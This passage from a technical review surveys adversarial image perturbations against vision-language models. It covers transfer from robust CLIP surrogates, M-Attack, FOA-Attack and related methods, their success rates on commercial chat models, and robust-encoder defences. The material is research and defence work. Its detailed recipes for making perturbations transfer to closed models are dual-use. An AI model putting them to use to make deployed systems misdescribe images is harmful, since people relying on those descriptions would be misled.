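| Attacked encoder | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
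| None | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images made against ordinary CLIP ruin the captions of a LLaVA that contains the same encoder, but have almost no effect on the versions of LLaVA that use the TeCoA and FARE encoders. One score rises from 88.3 to 92.2. Mei and colleagues computed the clean scores on all the photos and the attacked scores on a random 500, so a difference of about 4 points can come from the sample. The drop on Qwen-VL, from 138.5 to 131.2, isn't much larger than that.

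Images made against FARE lower Qwen-VL's score to 101.4 and nearly destroy MiniGPT-4's captions. Mei and colleagues note that the training that makes an encoder harder to attack also makes it more useful to an attacker. This advantage holds only when the attacker doesn't have the victim's encoder. Against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, images made against CLIP itself work far better than those made against either robust version.

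Transfer is also much weaker on some victims than on others. Qwen-VL, whose encoder is a large CLIP-style model, keeps 73 per cent of its clean score under attack from the best surrogate, even at a budget where a careful viewer might notice the change to the image. Its CIDEr score of 101 is about what LLaVA gets on clean photos with the FARE encoder, so most of Qwen-VL's captions must still describe the right scene.

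A second experiment by Mei and colleagues supports the effect on a different task. They attacked ALBEF, a model that matches images with texts. Replacing ordinary CLIP with FARE as the surrogate raised the attack's success rate from 16.6 to 35.4 per cent when ALBEF searched for texts, and from 32.2 to 48.8 per cent when it searched for images. The gains were about 10 percentage points against a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder.

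### Why would robustness help the attacker?

Mei and colleagues propose that ordinary CLIP has weaknesses peculiar to it, which faint, fine-grained noise can exploit. An attack on CLIP finds this noise first because it is the easiest way to change the output. FARE is insensitive to such noise, so an attack on FARE has to change features that carry the meaning of the picture. Other encoders rely on similar features, so the same changes affect them too.

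Their evidence is a set of heatmaps that follow the patch tokens over 100 attack steps. Images made against FARE shift CLIP's patch tokens strongly and early, while images made against CLIP hardly shift FARE's. The heatmaps also show that attacking FARE shifts CLIP's tokens more than attacking CLIP directly does. Yet the FARE images did less damage to the LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, leaving it with a score of 38.7, against 3.7 for the CLIP images. The damage must therefore depend on the direction of the shift as well as its size, and the heatmaps don't show direction.

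There is also a simpler explanation. Perturbations made against a robust encoder may cover the picture with coarser shapes that hide its content from any model, and to some extent from people. Several experiments could separate the two accounts:

- An experimenter could blur the perturbations made against CLIP and FARE by the same amount. If CLIP's weakness lies in fine-grained noise, its perturbations should lose most of their effect and FARE's should keep theirs.
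- Random noise as coarse and as strong as FARE's perturbations would show how much of the damage comes from simply covering the picture.
- A series of encoders trained from the same CLIP against budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would show whether transfer rises steadily with robustness.
- Measuring the shift in the patch tokens of Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 themselves would show whether the gain comes from cross-encoder transferability, as the explanation requires.

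Size alone doesn't make an encoder a good surrogate. Mei and colleagues also attacked the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL at 16/255 and tried the images on other models. Images made on Qwen-VL's encoder cut Qwen-VL's score to 19.3 but left LLaVA-1.5 at 119.4 and OpenFlamingo at 86.0, both above their usual clean scores. Images made on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder transferred about as poorly.

Mei and colleagues suggest that training on particular data has made these encoders too specialised. In a two-dimensional plot, the patch tokens of the three encoders form separate clusters. This is weak evidence because the coordinates of separately trained encoders have no common meaning, so two encoders could represent the same content and still form separate clusters.

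### Attacking many crops and many layers

An attacker can also try to keep the perturbation from depending on one encoder's habits. The Meticulous Adversarial Attack, which Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, introduced, enlarges the image by a factor of 1.25 to 2 and slides a crop window across it. Some of the steps are smaller than a patch. An object's edge that falls on the border between two patches in one crop therefore lies inside a patch in the next. For every crop $x'$ in the set $\mathcal{R}(I+\delta)$, the attack pushes the features away from those of the original at many layers $k$ of the encoder:

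$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{k} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{R}(I+\delta)} \cos\big(f^{k}(x'),\, f^{k}(I)\big)$$

A second term pushes the crops away from the image's caption. The early layers are useful because they detect edges and textures, which different encoders probably handle in similar ways.

The sliding crops matter most. In image-text search tests with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and ViT-L/14 as the victim, the full attack succeeded 54.4 per cent of the time at a budget of 4/255. Using only the final output instead of many layers reduced this to 45.0 per cent, and leaving out the sliding reduced it to 26.5 per cent. All three rates include the effect of changing one word in the text, which alone succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time, so the altered image added only 1.7 percentage points without the sliding crops.

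Captioning is a cleaner test because the attacker changes only the image. A plain attack with CLIP as the surrogate lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.4 to 128.2, while an attack with a better search method on the same surrogate lowered it to 107.5. Images made on ALBEF, which resembles BLIP more closely, lowered it to 84.0. Better search methods can thus recover some of the effect lost to a mismatched encoder, but the choice of surrogate again makes a large difference.

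The gains nearly disappeared on larger models. Zhang, Bai and Huang tried the images on MiniGPT-4 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and used CLIP's text encoders to compare the replies for altered and clean photos. The average cosine similarity was 0.793 on MiniGPT-4, against 0.811 for the plain attack, and 0.821 on Llama 3.2, against 0.834. Replies about unrelated photos would score 0.41 and 0.44, so the replies remained much closer to the originals than to random ones. The budget was a quarter of what Mei and colleagues used to damage MiniGPT-4's captions, which may explain part of the difference.

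It isn't clear how much of the remaining change comes from the attack, because chat models phrase their replies differently each time and the study gives no score for two replies to the same clean photo. Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.74 between such replies for a version of MiniGPT-4. They asked for captions of about ten words, whereas Zhang, Bai and Huang asked for detailed descriptions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a cosine of 0.793 could mostly reflect ordinary variation.

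## Tests on commercial models

Companies that sell access to chat models rarely disclose which vision encoder the models use, so an outside attacker has to rely on transfer from public encoders. In an early test, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) got Bard, then Google's chatbot, to describe 22 per cent of their altered images wrongly. Besides matching embeddings, their search varied the image's frequency content and favoured perturbations that keep working when pixel values shift slightly.

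Getting a commercial model to describe a chosen picture is harder. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran AttackVLM against recent models, with one CLIP encoder as the surrogate. Even at a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on at most 3 per cent of photos against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their own attack, M-Attack-V2, succeeded on 60, 61 and 97 per cent respectively. Both attacks match the embedding of a target picture. The difference comes from changes researchers made to the search between 2023 and 2026 to make the perturbation less specific to one encoder.

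The 2026 studies measure success in nearly the same way. The victim model describes both the altered photo and the target picture, and a judge model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.3, while most other studies set it at 0.5, so success rates from the two groups aren't directly comparable.

### Several encoders at once

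The simplest addition is to match the target on several encoders together. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder does little to the embeddings of the others, so the search has to find changes that work on all of them. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran four attacks with three CLIP encoders and then with only one. The success rates, in per cent, were:

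| Attack | GPT-5.4, three / one | Claude Opus 4.6, three / one | Gemini 3 Flash, three / one |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4 / 2.0 | 49.2 / 1.0 | 26.8 / 2.0 |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3 / 3.0 | 51.3 / 7.0 | 30.9 / 5.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9 / 7.0 | 64.5 / 13.0 | 47.5 / 7.0 |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5 / 6.0 | 76.8 / 23.0 | 50.8 / 14.0 |

The single-encoder rates are all whole numbers, so they probably come from 100 photos rather than the 1,000 used for the other rates. Even so, a fall from 49 to 1 per cent is far too large to be chance. None of the more refined techniques makes up for removing the extra encoders.

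The choice of encoders matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations transfer worst between encoders that cut the image into patches of different sizes. They tried pairs of CLIP encoders with equal patch sizes, and then a mixture of four encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
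| Two with 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two with 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Mixture of four | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Claude 3.7 would have seemed robust in a test that used only the 14-pixel pair of surrogates. A low success rate on a closed model may therefore just mean that the attacker picked the wrong surrogates.

Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B and the encoder DINOv2, raised M-Attack-V2's score further, from 60 to 73 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 61 to 75 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol. DINOv2 did badly as the only surrogate in Zhang and colleagues' untargeted tests, but it may be useful in a group because its quirks differ from CLIP's.

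### Random crops

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compares pieces of the two pictures instead of the whole pictures. In simplified form, its objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{k} \cos\big(f_k(c(I+\delta)),\; f_k(c^*(I^*))\big)$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th surrogate encoder, $I^*$ is the target picture, and $c$ and $c^*$ are crops that the attack draws at random at every step. To score well on many different crops, the perturbation has to put features of the target into many parts of the photo. It also can't rely on one exact alignment with the patch grid. This is presumably helpful against an unknown encoder, which may resize the photo or divide it differently.

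Zhao and colleagues found that this search produces almost unrelated gradients even for two crops of the photo that share most of their pixels. With the target crop fixed, the cosine similarity between the gradients fell below 0.1 once the two crops overlapped by less than 80 per cent. When the photo's crop and the target's crop both changed, as they do in M-Attack, the similarity was close to zero, so successive steps do little to reinforce one another. This happens because shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, which alters all the encoder's vectors.

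M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of $K$ crops at every step. If the gradient from a single crop has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of 0.1, for example, ten crops, the number used in the study, would reduce the variance to 19 per cent of its original value, and a hundred would reduce it only to 11 per cent. In practice, the similarity between gradients from successive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2.

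Unlike cropping the photo, which changes where the attack makes its edits, cropping the target picture changes the attack's goal. For example, a random crop of a street scene may contain a lamp post and no car. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the target only slightly. For variety, it retrieves a few similar pictures from a large photo collection and uses them as extra targets.

Removing both the averaging and the extra pictures reduced success from 68 to 49 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 58 to 32 per cent on the related GPT-6 Luna. These figures come from 100 pairs of pictures and aren't very stable. In the study's main comparison, M-Attack-V2 scored 76 per cent on GPT-6 Luna instead of 58, apparently with the same settings, so a difference of a few points in a test of this size is meaningless.

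### Matching groups of patches

M-Attack compares one summary vector per crop, usually derived from the class token, which leaves out much local detail. FOA-Attack, by Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), adds the patch tokens. It groups each picture's patch tokens into $K$ clusters by similarity and averages each cluster. Matching the tokens by position would make little sense, since the dog may stand where the target picture shows sky. For the dog photo, one cluster might cover the lawn and another the fur, while the target has clusters for the road and the car.

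Optimal transport then decides which cluster should move towards which. The method comes from the problem of shipping goods from several warehouses to several shops at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of a pair is one minus the cosine between its cluster averages $a_i$ and $b_j$:

$$\min_{P \geq 0} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\big), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}$$

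$P_{ij}$ is the weight the attack gives to pulling cluster $i$ of the photo towards cluster $j$ of the target. For example, say the lawn has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the road and 0.2 with the car, and the fur has 0.3 with the road and 0.4 with the car. Pairing lawn with road and fur with car gives a weighted cosine distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The opposite pairing gives 0.75, so the attack pulls the lawn towards the road and the fur towards the car.

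The constraint gives every cluster an equal share of the weight, even if nothing in the target resembles it. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) loosens the constraint in an extended attack called IAU-FOA. The higher a cluster's best cosine with any target cluster, the more strictly the attack enforces its share. In the example, the fur's best cosine is 0.4 and the lawn's is 0.8, so the attack would enforce the fur's share half as strictly as the lawn's. The idea is that a forced match probably depends on a coincidence in the surrogate and won't transfer.

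The study includes a theorem about the original, strict version of the matching. It compares one small step of an attack that uses optimal transport with one step of an attack that pulls every cluster equally towards every target cluster. There are two main assumptions:

- Each cluster has one correct counterpart, and on the surrogate its cosine with that counterpart is higher than with any other cluster by at least $\Delta$.
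- Pulling a correct pair together moves the victim model towards the target at a rate of about $A$, and pulling a wrong pair together moves it away at a rate of about $B$, with errors of at most $\xi$.

If the victim also responds smoothly to small changes, optimal transport brings it closer to the target than uniform matching does whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon \log K}{\Delta} + \frac{2\xi}{A+B} \;<\; 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

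where $\varepsilon$ is a smoothing constant in the transport calculation. With the study's values of 0.1 for $\varepsilon$ and 10 for $K$, the gap $\Delta$ has to exceed about 0.26 even if $\xi$ is zero. That is a demanding condition, and the fur in the example, with a gap of only 0.1, would fail it. Nobody outside the company can check the second assumption on a closed model. Jia and colleagues also point out that the real attack uses only the signs of the gradients, to which the result doesn't automatically carry over.

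In tests on six commercial models, with 100 pairs on each, the attack succeeded on average 69.2 per cent of the time without matching clusters, 81.2 per cent with strict transport and 85.5 per cent with the loosened version.

### Coarse targets, frequencies and lighting

Three attacks from 2026 each add another kind of variation or filtering. All three are based on the premise that fine detail in the target or the gradient tends to be specific to the surrogate.

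*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which starts with a coarse, blocky version of the target and sharpens it in stages, so the perturbation takes on the overall layout before the details. The attack also matches features from middle layers of each surrogate, choosing layers whose gradients point in roughly the same direction as the gradient for the final class token. It ignores the patches that least resemble the target.

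The middle layers mattered far more than the change in resolution. On GPT-5.4, success was 69 per cent for the full attack, 68 without the coarse stages and 36 without the middle layers. Kim and colleagues had also found that attacking middle layers worked well on LLaVA, although only for untargeted damage.

FRA-Attack, from Yuan and colleagues, separates slow variation from fast variation in both the patch tokens and the gradient. Across the patch tokens, it matches the fast part, which records how patches differ from one another. The slow part is what most of the patches have in common, and the class token already covers much of that. In the gradient, the attack keeps broad patterns of pixel changes and weakens fine ones. This second filter fits Mei and colleagues' explanation that robust surrogates succeed because ordinary CLIP has weaknesses to fine-grained noise that are specific to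 it.

Both filters helped on GPT-5.4, where the full attack had a success rate of 44.5 per cent and removing either filter lowered it by about 6 points. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing the gradient filter raised the success rate slightly, from 50.8 to 53.1 per cent.

IAU-FOA's other addition is to vary the lighting. At each step it makes darker, brighter and differently tinted copies of the altered photo and averages their gradients, so the perturbation can't depend on exact colours. Without these copies, average success on the six commercial models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent. But an older method called Admix, which also makes five altered copies per step, reached 81.8 per cent in the same attack. Most of the gain therefore comes from using varied copies of some kind, and less than 4 points from varying the lighting.

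### A thousand pairs of pictures

Jia and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on commercial models. They took 1,000 photos from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, resized them to 224 by 224 pixels and gave each a random MSCOCO photo as its target. The budget was 16/255, and the prompt was always "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". GPT-4o judged the similarity of the descriptions, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. All the attacks in the table used the same five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2. The success rates, in per cent, were:

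| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| M-Attack | 21.9 | 28.5 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 30.9 |
| FOA-Attack | 29.6 | 35.0 | 47.4 | 58.1 | 34.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 38.3 | 45.4 | 63.0 | 72.3 | 52.5 |
| MPCAttack | 39.0 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| IAU-FOA | 67.2 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 82.2 | 77.6 |

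MPCAttack, also from 2026, combines features from several kinds of vision model. Chain of Attack failed almost completely in these tests, although it had done well when Cao and colleagues gave it the victim's own encoder. This shows that success with a known encoder does little to predict success with an unknown one.

In August 2026 Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models. IAU-FOA succeeded on 61.4 per cent of pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6 with GPT-5.6 Terra, 55.7 with GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6 with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 1,000 pairs, chance would move these rates by about 3 points at most. The attack didn't depend on finding a target that already resembled the photo. On the six main models, the average CLIP similarity between the original photo and the target was 0.475 for successes and 0.466 for failures.

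Other groups obtained similar results for the older attacks. On GPT-5.4, Jia and colleagues measured 21.9 per cent for M-Attack and 38.3 per cent for M-Attack-V2. Wang and colleagues measured 23.0 and 36.9 per cent, and Yuan and colleagues 23.4 and 37.9 per cent. The studies share picture sources and some researchers, so they aren't fully independent confirmation.

The two studies' results differ much more for AnyAttack, which uses a network trained in advance to generate perturbations. It succeeded on 0.9 per cent of pairs with GPT-5.5 in Jia and colleagues' test, but on 22 per cent with the newer GPT-6 Astra in a 1,000-pair test by Zhao and colleagues. The second study's lower threshold of 0.3 can't fully explain the gap, because the average similarity on GPT-5.5 was only 0.032, which means at most 11 per cent of those scores could have reached 0.3. Either the two groups ran the attack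 differently or GPT-6 Astra is unusually vulnerable to it. The second explanation seems less likely because that model resisted other attacks.

### Older and newer models

The 2025 paper on M-Attack reported success rates above 90 per cent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Jia and colleagues got 28.5 per cent with the same method on GPT-5.5. Part of the drop comes from the success criterion, since the original study used a looser threshold of 0.3. Wang and colleagues re-ran M-Attack with a threshold of 0.5 and measured 68.1 per cent on GPT-4o and 23.0 per cent on GPT-5.4. The stricter threshold and other changes in the set-up probably account for about 25 points of the fall to 23.0 per cent, and the newer model for about 45.

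OpenAI's models have become harder to attack by Zhao and colleagues' measure as well. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 100 per cent with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, but on 60 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models became easier to attack, with success rising from 67 per cent with Claude 3.7 to 97 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge model changed between the older and newer tests, but a different judge is unlikely to produce opposite trends for two companies.

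Outside researchers can't tell why the trends differ. OpenAI may have trained its encoder to resist perturbations or switched to one that resembles CLIP less. The gain of 13 or 14 points from adding surrogates outside the CLIP family suggests that at least part of the resistance comes from the encoder's differences from CLIP.

Zhao and colleagues also ran several attacks on 1,000 pairs with five recent models. These rates, in per cent, use their looser threshold:

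| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best of three surrogates | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| M-Attack | 28 | 26 | 32 | 87 | 72 |
| FOA-Attack | 36 | 33 | 24 | 91 | 78 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 53 | 52 | 61 | 97 | 88 |

Extended reasoning made little difference to the success rate of FRA-Attack when Yuan and colleagues tested it on three models. Turning reasoning on changed the rate from 44.5 to 46.1 per cent on GPT-5.4, from 76.8 to 74.0 on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8 to 51.0 on Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the attack corrupts the visual features before reasoning begins, so reasoning can't recover the lost information.

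OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In some of Zhao and colleagues' examples, it remarked on odd visual artefacts. In one, it marked the middle of the picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but still described something close to the target. The model therefore had some evidence of tampering but didn't use it to reject the false content.

### Can people see the changes?

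A budget of 16/255 is twice what AttackVLM used, and some of the perturbations are visible. Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 photos, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked which were altered. At 16/255, people picked out 42 per cent of the altered photos and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8/255, they picked out 27 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent.

They also asked people to choose the 20 most altered of 40 photos. People chose 84 per cent of AnyAttack's images, 54 per cent of those from the method used on Bard, and about 30 per cent each for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. All 40 photos were altered, so these figures show how visible the attacks were relative to each other and aren't detection rates.

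Reducing the perturbation budget lowered the attack's success rate more on some models than on others. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98 per cent of pairs with Grok 4.7, 69 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 44 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. At 4/255, the rates fell to 57, 20 and 13 per cent, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the perturbations in successful cases contain clearer shapes related to the target. The attack may therefore work partly by drawing a faint copy of the target picture, which almost any encoder would pick up. If so, it depends less on a flaw shared by encoders than on their sensitivity to faint content that people overlook. A useful control would blend a weak copy of the target into the photo within the same pixel limit, without optimisation, and measure how often the models describe the target.

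### How similar is similar enough?

Comparing the victim's two captions has two advantages over the text similarity scores in the AttackVLM study. The reference is the victim's own description of the target picture, so a perfect attack should score close to 1 even if the victim describes that picture badly. Unrelated captions score near zero instead of around 0.5. Chain of Attack averaged 0.015 on the six commercial models.

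The judge may apply a looser standard to some victim models, though. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, Yuan and colleagues recorded success rates of 9 to 16 per cent for four weak attacks that scored 2 per cent or less on every other model. It seems unlikely that all four attacks transferred only to Gemma. The same pattern would appear if Gemma wrote vague captions that fit many pictures.

A score of 0.5 is a modest standard. The judge's instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to captions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to captions that share only the general theme. If the target is a red sports car parked on a street, "a vintage car in a showroom" could plausibly pass at 0.5. At Zhao and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, a caption about a motorcycle race might pass too.

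Wang and colleagues published PRAF-Attack's success rates at several thresholds, in per cent:

| Victim | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
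| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 |

On GPT-5.4, raising the success threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes a third of the successes, and fewer than a third remain at 0.8. At 0.9, a score the judge should give only to nearly equivalent captions, the success rate drops to 20.6 per cent on GPT-4o and lies between 11.4 and 39.5 per cent on six open models. Some of the loss at 0.9 may not reflect a failure of the attack, since two differently worded descriptions of the same picture could also score below 0.9. Scoring pairs of captions of the same target would show the highest success rate a perfect attack could reach.

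Jia and colleagues do not report success rates at stricter thresholds, but their average similarity scores allow a rough estimate. IAU-FOA averaged 0.561 on GPT-5.5, close to the 0.556 that PRAF-Attack averaged on Gemini 3.1, where it succeeded on 25.5 per cent of pairs at a threshold of 0.8. If the two sets of scores have a similar spread, IAU-FOA's success rate on GPT-5.5 would fall from 69.6 per cent to about 25 per cent at that threshold.

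Zhao and colleagues also check replies against keywords that people wrote for each target picture. With M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 97 per cent of replies passed the similarity test, but 48 per cent matched all the keywords. On GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60 and 20 per cent. The attacker usually gets the right kind of subject into the description, but much less often the whole scene.

### What a changed caption leaves open

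In these tests, the model had to describe an ordinary photo, and an attack succeeded if it made the model describe a different ordinary photo. Neither description would break a safety rule, so success in these tests is no evidence that a jailbreak would work. The compositional attacks did jailbreak LLaVA, but LLaVA had weak safety training and the attacker had access to its encoder.

The tests are equally weak evidence about hidden instructions. Captions of everyday photos don't measure how well small lettering would transfer to an unknown encoder, and in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, models often read a command written in an image without following it.

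The harm an attack can do also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as areas of risk. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays and reached success rates of 97 per cent on GPT-4o, 83 per cent on Claude 3.7 and 95 per cent on Gemini 2.5, at a threshold of 0.3. But the targets were still everyday photos, so the models described an X-ray as an unrelated scene, which a doctor would notice immediately. Making a model report a tumour in a healthy lung would require a small, precise change to the description, and results at stricter thresholds suggest that the attacks are weakest at this kind of precision.

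These experiments also gave the model only the altered photo. The CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues rarely worked on GPT-4o when the altered picture was a small part of a web page. A newer attack might do better, but a success rate measured on a single full-size photo can't be assumed to hold in that setting.

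## Tests of defences

A defence works if the model still describes an altered photo correctly, for example by calling a dog a dog when the attacker wants "a red sports car". This is a stricter standard than a low attack success rate, because a model that writes useless captions for every picture also has a low attack success rate. Tests should therefore score the model's captions and answers on both clean and altered photos.

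### Replacing the encoder

A defender can replace the encoder in LLaVA or OpenFlamingo with an adversarially trained one without changing the rest of the model. A classifier trained on altered images learns to give them the correct label, but the correct output for an encoder is less obvious.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labels. It takes photos from ImageNet and turns the 1,000 class names into sentences $t_k$ such as "a photo of a golden retriever". It then trains the image encoder $f$ so that even an altered photo matches the sentence for its own class $y$ best:

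$$\min_f \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_k))\big)}$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this in *Robust CLIP*. The only texts the loss uses are the 1,000 class names, so training can distort how the encoder represents everything else. The loss also doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, but LLaVA's projector receives them at their original lengths. Training could double the length of every vector without changing the loss, and the projector would then get inputs unlike any it was trained on.

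Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a copy $f_0$ of the original CLIP encoder and trains the new one so that the embedding of an altered photo stays near the original embedding of the clean photo:

$$\min_f \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The same loss keeps the embeddings of clean photos close to their original values, so the projector and the language model don't need retraining. Training takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP. As written, the formula covers only the single vector in CLIP's shared space, but LLaVA reads the patch tokens. Only a test on the whole model can show whether those tokens are protected too.

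Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with a series of end-to-end attacks that know the correct captions and answers. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and accuracy on VQAv2:

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
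| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE lowers performance on clean photos less than TeCoA does, and it usually protects captions better. But under attack at 4/255, even the best encoder leaves LLaVA with about a third of its original caption score. On clean photos, replacing the original encoder most affects the reading of text. With the stronger FARE encoder, accuracy on TextVQA falls from 37.1 to 27.6 per cent. The results on OpenFlamingo are similar. Its COCO score falls from 79.7 to 74.1 on clean photos and rises from 1.1 to 22.8 under attack at 4/255.

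An attacker with access only to the robust encoder can still greatly reduce a model's performance. When Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack directly on the robust encoders, LLaVA lost about half of its caption score with FARE and more than two thirds with TeCoA. FARE's lead over TeCoA is much larger here than under end-to-end attacks, probably because FARE was trained to keep the encoder's output from shifting, and VEAttack works by shifting it. TeCoA protects only the ranking of class names.

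### Chosen sentences and transferred images

The robust encoders look far better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write one of six exact texts, such as a warning to sell one's stocks or a link to a website, using 25 photos for each text. The attack always succeeded with ordinary CLIP, but it never succeeded with either encoder trained at 4/255, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, even though each attack ran for 10,000 steps. With the encoders trained at 2/255, it succeeded in 2 or 3 per cent of cases at the larger budget.

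These zeros don't apply to embedding matching, where any description of a sports car would satisfy the attacker. They also depend on the budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, repeated the test with ten photos per text at 16/255, the budget common in attacks on commercial models. The attack then succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time against FARE and 26.7 per cent against TeCoA.

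The attacks lowered caption quality even when they failed to produce their target text. At 4/255, where none succeeded, LLaVA's captions averaged a CIDEr score of 80.4 with FARE and 65.2 with TeCoA. The same study reported clean scores of 106.8 and 94.0, measured on a larger set of photos. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA resists the stronger attack partly because LLaVA relies less on the picture when using it.

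Like VEAttack's images, end-to-end images made against ordinary CLIP do little harm once the encoder has changed. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images that cut the original LLaVA's caption score to 3.1 left LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder at 105.3, about the same as on clean photos. Images made against OpenFlamingo lowered the original LLaVA to 25.5 but left the FARE version at 108.8. This protection depends on the attacker using the wrong surrogate. TeCoA and FARE are both public, and robust encoders make better surrogates than ordinary CLIP.

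### Adversarial training from the start

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune an already trained encoder on a fairly small set of photos. Wang and colleagues instead trained a CLIP-style encoder, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start, using a web dataset of about a billion image-text pairs. They then built a LLaVA model, ΔLLaVA, on this encoder. In a second stage, they altered the pictures in LLaVA's instruction data to make the correct next word less likely, and trained the model to write the correct word anyway. This produced Δ²LLaVA, which has versions trained at 4/255 and 8/255.

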